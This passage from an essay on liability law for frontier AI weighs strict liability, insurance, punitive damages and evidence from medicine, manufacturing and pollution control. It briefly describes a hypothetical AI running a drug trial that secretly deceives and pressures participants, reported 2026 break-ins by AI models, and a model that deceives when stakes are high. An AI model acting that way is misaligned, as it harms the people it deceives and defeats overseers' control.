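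Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion before safety costs, and a disaster would cost $200 billion, which the developer could pay. Under reasonable care or a state-of-the-art duty, the developer would spend $400 million on safety, release the model and keep $600 million. The public would bear $1.2 billion in expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that expected harm as well, which would bring its total cost to $1.6 billion. It would not release the model, because that is more than the model would earn.

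Whether strict liability leads to the better outcome depends on how much the model is worth to people other than the developer. If users and the public would get more than $600 million in benefits that the developer cannot charge for, society is worse off without the model.

### Races between developers

If a developer spends four weeks testing a model on a cyber range and a rival launches first, the developer loses profit on top of the price of the range. Most of that profit goes to the rival, so the loss to society is much smaller than the loss to the developer. A developer that counts all its lost profit as a cost of testing will take less care than it should.

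In the $10 billion disaster example, suppose that raising safety spending from $50 million to $120 million also causes a delay that moves $100 million in profit to a rival. Under strict liability, stopping at $50 million costs the developer $250 million in total and spending the extra money costs it $300 million, so it stops. Under reasonable care, spending the extra money costs only $220 million, because the developer no longer pays damages, so it goes ahead. The reasonable care result holds only if the court refuses to count profit lost to a rival as part of the burden of taking care.

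A regulator can do better by making every developer wait. Nobody then gains from going first, and each developer needs much less persuasion.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, thinks the race between frontier developers influences them more than any shortage of assets does. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash against an accident. These executives believe whoever wins the race will decide a great deal about the future, and a start-up that falls behind may lose its investors long before any disaster.

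Competition improves some kinds of safety. A chatbot that invents facts loses customers, so developers work hard to fix that fault even without the threat of a lawsuit. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that customers and regulators may already put enough pressure on manufacturers that, for many products, liability adds little safety while raising prices. But the hospital's patients were not the developer's customers and could not have switched to a safer model, so the threat of lawsuits matters much more for preventing harm to strangers like them.

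Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risk includes reports that they rushed tests for dangerous abilities or ran them after release. OpenAI's two-week pause and its shelving of a finished model, both in 2026, are evidence that competition does not always override safety.

### Insurance

Liability insurance makes a judgment-proof developer pay for part of a disaster in advance. Suppose the law requires the developer with $20 billion to buy another $20 billion of cover, and the insurer sets the premium by how much care the developer takes. The developer now faces $40 billion of a $200 billion loss. If meeting the duty of care ends liability, the developer spends the full $400 million on care, because spending only $120 million would cost it $440 million in total. Under strict liability, it would still spend only $120 million, because full care would cost it $640 million in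 total.

If the premium doesn't depend on how careful the developer is, insurance gives the developer less reason to spend on safety. The insurer pays for a disaster, while the developer keeps whatever it saves by skipping precautions, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting their customers and by charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout concedes that insurers sometimes do none of this. Some have underpriced risks to win business or helped customers hide information.

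Trout nevertheless sees a strong case for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, which ordinary policies almost certainly exclude. One standard exclusion is the failure of critical infrastructure, so the developer in the grid case is probably not insured for the blackout. Trout wants the law to encourage one specialised insurer, preferably a mutual that the developers own together, and to bar a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. He works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

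His model is American nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin all of them, and set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. The industry's mutual insurer requires membership in the institute and uses its inspections to set premiums. The owners already had liability insurance from a conventional insurer before 1979, but it did not prevent the accident. The structure of the insurance market seems to matter more than whether a company has a policy.

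Trout estimates that commercial insurers can probably cover no more than about $20 billion for one company, a tenth of the loss from the larger disaster in the example. They would also have to price a risk that nobody has measured. Franzoni (2025), in *Efficient Liability Law with Costly Insurance*, reports that insurers often add 30 to 40 percent to the expected loss even for ordinary risks, and concludes that courts should require more care when insurance is expensive. By that reasoning, a reasonable frontier developer should spend somewhat more on safety than the simple calculation suggests.

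### Who pays for better safety methods

These calculations all assume a fixed set of safety methods, but inventing a new one may be the most valuable thing a developer can do. Suppose $150 million of research would produce a method that cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.8 percent to 0.4 percent, and that each of five developers could then use it at almost no cost.

Society should pay for this research because the method would reduce expected harm by $40 million for each of the five developers' models, or $200 million in all. Under strict liability, a developer would save only its own $40 million, so none would do the research alone. Under reasonable care, a developer that already spends $120 million on safety pays no damages, so it would save nothing. Once the method exists, a court may also expect the developer to use it, so the research could make its legal position worse.

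Under a state-of-the-art duty, a developer that invents a new safety method has to use it, but so do its rivals. If the method costs the inventor $10 million a year to run and each rival $60 million, because the rivals' systems work differently, the inventor gains an advantage of $50 million a year over each of them, which could repay the research.

A state-of-the-art standard gives developers a reason to invent safety methods that rivals find expensive to copy, which may not be the methods that save the most lives. If rivals could adopt a new method at lower cost than its developer could, the developer has a reason to keep the method secret or not to invent it. Companies that all want to avoid higher costs might also tacitly agree not to advance the state of the art.

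Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni (2013), in *Innovative Negligence Rules*, recommend judging a company mainly by the safety it achieves, not by what it spends. Suppose a developer finds a way to reach a 0.8 percent risk for $60 million instead of $120 million. It keeps the $60 million saving if the court requires that level of risk, but not if the court requires $120 million in spending. The EU code follows the better approach when it lets a developer replace the leading method with a cheaper one that is equally safe.

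But nobody can measure such a small risk, so courts may have to look at effort instead. Dari-Mattiacci and Franzoni address a related problem in the version of their paper published a year later. They conclude that when a court cannot verify what it cost a company to adopt a new technology, it should deliberately set the standard of care too high or too low, depending on whether the technology reduces or increases expected harm.

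They also recommend strict liability where the company that causes the harm could invent something to reduce it, and negligence where the victim could. The grid attack fits both descriptions, since the developer could invent a better filter and the grid's operator could invent better defences. But the patients in the hospital could do nothing, and the developer knows its own model best, so on balance this argument favours strict liability.

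### Whether a developer looks for danger

Some rules excuse a company for dangers that nobody knew about, which can discourage it from looking for them. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster in a way no one has thought of. Finding the danger would cost $20 million in original research, and fixing it would cost another $30 million.

If a strictly liable developer with no defence suspected a risk carrying $100 million in expected damages, it would spend the $50 million to avoid them. A developer with a defence for unknowable dangers would pay nothing if it did not look for the danger. If it looked and found the danger, it would lose the defence and have to pay for the repair.

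The European defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect using accessible knowledge, so a developer gains nothing by ignoring published tests. However, it still discourages research that goes beyond those tests. Negligence law can also discourage such research, because what a developer knows can raise the standard of care it owes.

Ben-Shahar's survey describes a refinement called "expensive foreseeability", under which a court excuses only the risks that would have cost too much to foresee. The court would hold a developer liable if, for example, $50 million of research and repair would have prevented $100 million in expected harm. This would give developers the right incentive, but the court would have to work out what research that nobody did would have cost and found.

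Courts can judge a product by what people know at the time of the trial, as New Jersey's did in *Beshada*. Ignorance is then no excuse, so the company should want to learn about dangers early. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, agrees that this use of hindsight turns negligence into something close to strict liability, but shows that it can have perverse effects on products already in use.

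In one model, a manufacturer has private evidence that its product may be harmful. A recall would prevent future injuries, but it would also show people already injured whom to sue, including those who would never have linked their injuries to the product. When Bayer recalled its cholesterol drug Baycol, the number of lawsuits rose from none to nearly 15,000 within a year. The manufacturer may therefore keep selling a product it ought to withdraw, and heavier liability makes this more likely. Heavier liability also gives it less reason to pay for a study of the danger, because a study is useful only to a company that would act on the result.

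Ben-Shahar would reduce the liability of manufacturers that recall their products. The case for this is weaker for AI, because he models a court that can never verify what the manufacturer knew. An AI developer's test logs can show what it knew, and European courts can order it to produce them. A developer can also repair a model on its own servers with a routine update, which attracts less attention than a recall. But liability could strongly discourage a developer from withdrawing an agent that had been damaging customers' data unnoticed for months, since the withdrawal would tell thousands of people why their files had disappeared.

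### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) makes the fullest argument for strict liability as the main way to govern frontier AI. Weil wants developers to pay for the risks they impose on people who have no say. He thinks reasonable care is not enough because it requires only well-established precautions, which may not work.

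In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares a developer to the driver of a large SUV who hits someone. In a negligence case, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but doesn't question whether he needed such a big car. Similarly, it would ask whether the developer ran the usual tests, without considering whether anyone should have released a system its makers did not understand. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether even the best methods were good enough.

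He also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply, since no jury has to decide what care a reasonable AI developer would have taken. This is a strong point, given the lack of agreed methods that Choi and others describe. Under strict liability, the developer, which knows most about its model, judges how much care to take.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability stops a release only when the expected harm is greater than the benefits, and that governments can subsidise AI research that helps the public without excusing companies from liability for the harm they cause. This reply works if the subsidies go to the right projects. The developer in the earlier example would need a subsidy because it could not charge for its model's large benefits.

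### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil writes that most of the expected harm from AI comes from disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He accepts that ordinary damages cannot deter such disasters, so he proposes making developers pay for them in advance, through punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

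He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and secretly deceives and pressures people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million in ordinary damages. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

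A $2 billion award fully deters a developer from taking a $2 billion risk only if the system was certain to end up in court. If one such system in ten causes a near miss, the developer expects to pay only $200 million, and the award would have to be $20 billion to deter it fully. As near misses become rarer, the necessary award grows until no company could pay it.

Weil recognises this limit and calculates that, with a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a disaster a thousand times the most a company can insure. With ten near misses, they can cover only ten times that amount. A developer with $20 billion that might cause a $200 billion disaster would be just within the limit if there were ten near misses for every catastrophe, but each award would take everything it has. The break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models in the summer of 2026 suggest that near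 misses do happen, but they don't show how many to expect for each catastrophe.

Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophes. A system trained never to deceive people in small matters might still deceive them when the stakes were high enough. Weil conceded this danger in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants awards to depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That is sensible, but a jury would have to estimate that reduction too.

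American law does not allow such awards yet. Courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they resist awards many times larger than the harm. In the drug trial, the punitive award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. For the largest risks, he would also require insurance coverage that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. A developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not release the model, so this requirement would work much like a licence.

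### The Future of Life Institute's bill

The Future of Life Institute published a second model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), in the same month as its product liability bill. The Act would put strict liability into state law by declaring the development, training and release of a frontier model to be an abnormally dangerous activity. It covers developers that have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in a training run, although the figure is in brackets for each state to settle.

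Liability begins when a model causes any one of four kinds of harm:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- serious injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion in property damage

A developer can reach the thresholds for deaths, injuries and property damage through many small incidents over twelve months. A city-wide blackout would qualify on its own, so the hospital would have to prove that the model caused the blackout, but not that the developer was careless or the model defective. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), argues that carelessness and defects are impossible to prove when the evidence is inaccessible inside the developer's laboratories.

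A victim could collect the full damages from any one of the frontier developers that contributed to the model, just as the institute's product liability bill would allow a victim to collect them from any one of the liable companies. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Businesses that only use or resell the model would be exempt from the bill, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses.

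Courts usually reserve strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and dangerous. That makes it difficult to apply to AI, which is now very common, even if only a few companies train frontier models. The bill avoids this difficulty because a statute can drop the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this requirement is a mistake, because the advantages of strict liability depend on how dangerous an activity is.

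But the bill does little about judgment-proof developers, because it requires no insurance and creates no punitive damages for near misses. Weil's drug trial would fall far below the bill's thresholds. With or without the bill, the developer with $20 billion would spend $120 million to guard against a $200 billion disaster. The state's attorney general could seek penalties, with no cap per violation when critical infrastructure fails, but a penalty imposed after a blackout would come out of the same $20 billion as the victims' compensation.

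Under the bill's thresholds, a model that causes 99 deaths and $900 million in damage might create no liability, though ordinary negligence and product liability law would still apply. The bill would be much stronger with Weil's insurance requirement.

Other objections apply to strict liability in any form. Franzoni finds that negligence is the better rule when harms are correlated and victims are numerous, if people dislike uncertain risks. A blackout is such a harm because one flaw injures a whole city at once. Strict liability would put the entire loss on one company, but negligence would leave it with hospital patients, who are hardly better able to bear it.

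Strict liability can also make potential victims less careful. A grid operator that expected full compensation might delay replacing its old control systems, which would make the attack easier. The usual remedy is to reduce the damages awarded to a careless victim, and a state that adopted the bill should say clearly that its courts can do this.

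## Evidence from medicine, manufacturing and pollution control

Economic models show how a developer would respond to each standard if it weighed costs and damages accurately, which real companies may not do. Nobody seems to have measured how AI developers respond yet, because the lawsuits are recent and few have reached a judgment. But economists have studied how doctors, manufacturers and power companies reacted when their legal risks or duties changed.

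### Doctors judged by custom

Medicine provides the best evidence on custom as a legal standard, because American courts have usually judged doctors by what other doctors do. Many states once compared doctors only with others in the same area. Over several decades, these states switched one after another to a national comparison, so a surgeon who had always followed local practice could fail to meet the new standard.

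Michael Frakes, a law professor and economist, treated these switches as a natural experiment. In a 2013 article in the *American Economic Review*, he estimated that switching closed 30 to 50 percent of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and the national rate. *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards* (2015), which Frakes wrote with two co-authors, used yearly surgery rates for individual counties. Local rates again moved towards national ones after a switch, more so in rural counties.

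That is a large response to a change in a legal rule, but convergence does not necessarily improve care. A county whose surgeons operated more than average would converge by operating less. In the 2013 study, Frakes found no change in patients' health.

Frakes and Jena suggest why malpractice law seems to have only a limited effect on the quality of care. Most earlier research looked at reforms such as caps on damages, which change what a careless doctor pays but leave the standard of care at whatever doctors usually do. Under that standard, higher damages mainly give doctors a stronger reason to keep to their usual practice. Frakes and Jena found signs that doctors respond more when the law changes the standard itself.

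This evidence supports the worry about relying on custom for frontier AI. A developer with weak tests would probably improve them to match its rivals, but the most careful developer would have no legal reason to stay ahead. Custom is also much less stable with five developers than with hundreds of thousands of doctors, because one developer that cuts its tests changes the practice of a fifth of the industry.

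Doctors could also learn the national practice from journals and colleagues, but an AI developer cannot copy a test that its rival keeps secret. A standard based on custom would therefore probably work faster for published safety frameworks than for private cyber ranges.

### Liability costs and research spending

The standard study of liability and innovation in manufacturing, *Product liability, research and development, and innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993), compares liability costs with research spending and new products at American firms, using data from 1980 to 1984. Innovation rose with expected liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, but fell when they were very high. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 percent, for example from 4 percent of sales to 4.6 percent.

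This is good evidence against the claim that any increase in liability reduces innovation. It is weaker evidence that liability makes products safer, because the 15 percent covers all research, including work on faster engines as well as better brakes. Innovation can also raise liability costs, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Alaimo, Alessi and colleagues' *Analysis of the Economic Impact of the Development Risk Clause* cites Viscusi's finding that liability premiums as a share of sales were 5 percent higher at firms with significant product patents.

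It is harder to decide where a frontier developer falls on this curve. The manufacturers in the study had insurance premiums and a history of claims to measure. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide will soon give a developer a similar record, and the study gives some reason to expect these lawsuits to encourage research on safer chatbots. But a blackout that has never happened does not appear in any claims history, even if it accounts for most of the harm the developer might cause.

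*Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, makes the opposite case for Europe, estimating that legal uncertainty reduces economic output, most of all in industries such as software and AI. However, its measures of uncertainty cover a broad range of legal risks that businesses perceive. A company might be worried about tax, employment law or slow courts, so the estimate cannot show what a particular standard of care would cost.

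### Medical devices and the companies that supply them

Liability can also affect companies that never sell the final product. Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and injured patients sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Other suppliers of polymers, the plastics used in implants, suddenly faced a much greater risk of being sued.

*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compared innovation in implants and in unaffected technologies before and after liability risk rose. It found a large fall in implant innovation but no significant change in polymer patenting. A likely explanation is that polymer suppliers had many other customers, while implant makers had few other sources of material. The study did not measure whether the lost implants would have been safe.

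Frontier developers also depend on suppliers, including cloud companies and outside testers. Suppliers are most likely to withdraw when they earn little from a customer whose product could ruin them. A cloud company that earns billions of dollars from a developer would probably keep selling, but a small testing organisation might not. The study therefore supports giving testers some protection from lawsuits, but it doesn't show that they need protection as broad as the FRONTIER Act would give them.

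The jaw-implant case also shows that victims can turn to other companies when the one mainly responsible has no money left. If a $200 billion disaster bankrupted an AI developer, its victims would likewise look for anyone else who could pay.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), matched lawsuits against leading medical-device companies with the products those companies introduced. After litigation over one type of device, the defendants and their competitors became less likely to introduce new products of that type. The decline did not spread to other types of device. The companies did not slow their patenting either, so they apparently kept inventing but became more reluctant to sell the results.

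A legislature might want that from an AI developer that cannot control its model. But a heart valve and an artificial hip are separate products, while one AI model can write software, answer medical questions and attack a power grid. If fear of a blackout delays the model's release, it delays the other uses too. Restricting only the dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's hacking, would make the effect more like what happened with medical devices.

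Public fear can encourage inventions that improve safety. In late 2009, the press reported extensively on CT scanners that had accidentally given patients too much radiation. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) used data on patents and federal product clearances, and found that the scare led companies to develop more technologies that reduced the risk and to release more new products.

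The study examined the effect of a change in how people perceived the risk, not a change in liability. Hospitals can choose to buy safer scanners, but people in a blacked-out city mostly have no such choice.

The scanner makers could redesign the product that frightened people, but a polymer supplier could do little to make a jaw implant safer except refuse to sell the polymer. This is a reason to place most of the liability for a dangerous model on its developer, which can retrain the model or add safeguards, rather than on a business that only resells access and usually can't do either.

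### Scrubbers and the 90 percent rule

The most useful evidence on required technology comes from coal-fired power stations. Under the 1977 amendments to the US Clean Air Act, most new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the sulphur dioxide from their exhaust, although plants with low enough emissions had to remove only 70 percent. Congress required scrubbers partly to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, since plants could otherwise have met the limits by burning cleaner coal.

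The Clean Air Act of 1990 replaced this rule with tradable permits. From 1995, the dirtiest plants needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and a plant that cut its emissions could sell the permits it no longer needed.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, combined records of 180 scrubbers with American patents on controlling sulphur dioxide to test whether new inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run or better at removing pollution.

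| | Before the 1990 Act | After the 1990 Act |
|---|---|---|
| New scrubbers removing more than 90 percent | 17 percent of those under the 1977 rule | 85 percent |
| Relevant patents granted per year | 71 | 66 |
| Gain in removal from one patent, after four years | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Yearly saving per scrubber from one patent, after four years | $4,077 | $6,445 |

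Inventors produced slightly more patents under the old rule. Their inventions cut operating costs but had no detectable effect on how much pollution a scrubber removed. A power company gained nothing by removing 95 percent when the law required 90. After 1990, a year's patents together raised removal by about 1.6 percentage points and also reduced costs.

Popp considered whether the older inventions could have improved removal but went unused because nobody needed them. He recalculated the results assuming that a patent has its greatest effect after 17 years, which would put the peak for inventions of the late 1970s in the mid-1990s. The older inventions still made almost no difference to removal.

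The comparison has limits. Only 26 of the scrubbers are from after 1990. By then plants could switch to low-sulphur coal, which had become much cheaper, so the companies that still chose scrubbers may have been those with the most to gain from good scrubbers. Popp's statistical model includes the price of that coal but may not capture every reason for a company's choice.

Suppose a law required every frontier developer to use a filter that stopped 90 percent of known jailbreaks. Popp's results suggest that developers would work hard to make such a filter cheaper, but not to build one that stopped 99 percent. The EU code creates a similar incentive by allowing cheaper tests that are equally safe.

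However, the scrubber rule was a fixed number, while a state-of-the-art duty rises when somebody invents a better method. Companies may then hold back improvements to avoid a stricter standard, which Popp calls the ratchet effect. His study is strong evidence against a fixed list of AI tests, but he did not test for this effect, so the study does not show how well a moving standard would work.

Requiring a technology can still lead an industry to develop its first good methods. David Hounshell of Carnegie Mellon and his co-authors found that in Japan, Germany and the United States, patents on controls for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power stations, came only after strict regulation. One highly effective method later became cheaper as companies gained experience with it. A rule requiring realistic cyber ranges might similarly create a market for them and make the second generation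 much cheaper than $5 million, even if it did little to encourage anything better.

In a separate study of nitrogen oxide controls, Popp found that inventors responded to regulation in their own country but not to regulation abroad. Europe's code may influence American AI developers more than this finding suggests, because a power station is subject only to local law, while a developer usually sells the same model on both continents. Popp also found that American inventors built on earlier foreign patents, which they could do because patents are public. A European duty to build better ranges would therefore help American developers less if the best ranges stayed secret.

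### Countries without the development-risk defence

Finland and Luxembourg have never let manufacturers defend themselves by arguing that a defect was undiscoverable, so comparing them with the rest of the EU might show whether this defence protects innovation. The European Commission paid the Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin, to study the question, and Alaimo and colleagues reported the results in 2004.

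They saw no sign that the lack of the defence had held back Finland, which scored well above the European average on most measures of innovation. Insurers did not treat exports to Finland or Luxembourg as riskier, and 94 percent of the producers who answered took no special precautions when selling there. By contrast, insuring exports to the United States could cost two to ten times as much as insuring exports elsewhere.

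This is a weak test, as the researchers recognised. Liability depends on where a company sells a product, not where it makes it, so a Finnish manufacturer can use the defence for most of its European sales. The two countries are also too small a part of the European market to change what a large company does. Most AI developers probably would not redesign a model for Finland, a country of under six million people.

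The researchers also surveyed companies, consumer groups, insurers and governments. They contacted 291 and got 89 replies, only 24 of them from producers. When asked what they would do without the defence, 36 percent of producers said they would spend more on safety research, 32 percent said they would look for insurance, and 24 percent said they would stop or greatly reduce innovation. That last figure represents about six producers, who have an interest in keeping the defence.

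The countries and industries without the defence showed no significant harm. Alaimo and colleagues still concluded that the defence was important for innovation and that removing it would be extremely expensive. Their evidence does not support such a strong conclusion, because it rests largely on theory and on what producers said.

The study is more useful on which industries the defence suits badly. In a competitive industry that learns about hazards from outside researchers, the defence rewards companies for keeping up with published science. But in a concentrated industry that produces most of the relevant knowledge itself, it gives companies a reason to keep known defects secret and not to advance the state of the art. The researchers cited the tobacco companies, which withheld what they knew about the dangers of smoking. They also thought that where technology moves quickly, the defence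 does nothing to stop a company from developing products faster than it learns how safe they are.

Frontier AI fits both descriptions of a badly suited industry, because a handful of developers control access to their models and the industry changes faster than almost any the researchers could have had in mind. Outside testers such as AISI and METR reduce the problem by producing knowledge that developers do not control. The new directive also helps, since courts can now order developers to disclose their test records. Neither outside testing nor disclosure gives developers much reason to fund research that nobody has done yet.

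One of the study's proposals would do so. A company would stay strictly liable for defects that the state of the art could reveal. For other defects, it could escape liability only by showing that its decision to sell was not reckless and that it had done reasonable research to advance safety knowledge. If the grid attacker used an ability that no existing test could find, the developer would have to show that it had done serious research on hacking, not just run tests developed by others.

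Because courts would find it hard to decide how much research was reasonable, the researchers suggested reserving the rule for very large cases, such as a city-wide blackout. For frontier AI, this seems better than either keeping the defence unchanged or holding developers liable for dangers that no reasonable amount of research would have revealed.

The researchers also noticed that managers turn strict liability into procedures. An employee who follows the procedures has done the job properly, even if the product later hurts someone. An engineer at a frontier developer might therefore see little difference between reasonable care and a state-of-the-art duty, since both would arrive as a list of tests to run before release. The important questions are how quickly the company updates the list and whether anyone can delay the release when the tests on it are not enough.

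### A few developers and disasters that have not happened

All of these studies measure something that happens often. Surgeons operate every day, companies file patents every year, and engineers can measure how well a scrubber works. Nobody can be nearly as precise about the chance that an AI model will cause a citywide blackout.

The success of the 1990 Clean Air Act would be hard to repeat for AI. Officials could count the tons of sulphur dioxide a power company removed, so permits could reward it for each extra ton. A regulator could similarly reward AI developers for lowering something measurable, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. That would probably encourage better filters, as permits encouraged better scrubbers. But sulphur dioxide is itself the pollution, whereas jailbreak tests are only indirect evidence of how a real attack might go, so developers could improve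 their test results without reducing the danger much.

Older industries also learned from their accidents. Alaimo and colleagues attribute much of the safety of modern cars to a century of studying crashes. With a rare catastrophe, the first accident may be the one the law was supposed to prevent. Near misses are the best available substitute for studying such accidents, so the 2026 break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models are valuable evidence if the companies disclose enough about them.

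Averages from these studies are also less informative about frontier AI because it has so few developers. An average across 180 scrubbers is fairly informative about the next scrubber, because one unusual manager hardly affects it. With five frontier developers, one chief executive who thinks winning the race is worth any fine could defeat a rule that works well on average. The studies are therefore better evidence of which way a standard pushes companies than of how far a particular developer will move.

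The evidence that applies best to frontier AI shows how people and companies respond when they know exactly what the law requires. Doctors moved towards the standard of practice that courts used to judge them, and power companies bought scrubbers that met the numerical requirement but mostly did not exceed it. Neither response depends on accidents being common. A frontier developer with a clear, enforceable duty to run a cyber range would probably run one, but like the power companies, it would have little reason to do more unless the law or its customers rewarded it for doing so.

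Europe's new liability rules will not provide a clean test of any of this, because developers will sell the same model in countries with and without the defence. A better study would track each developer's safety spending and test results, starting before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. The AI Office could collect some of those figures, which companies do not currently publish in a comparable form.
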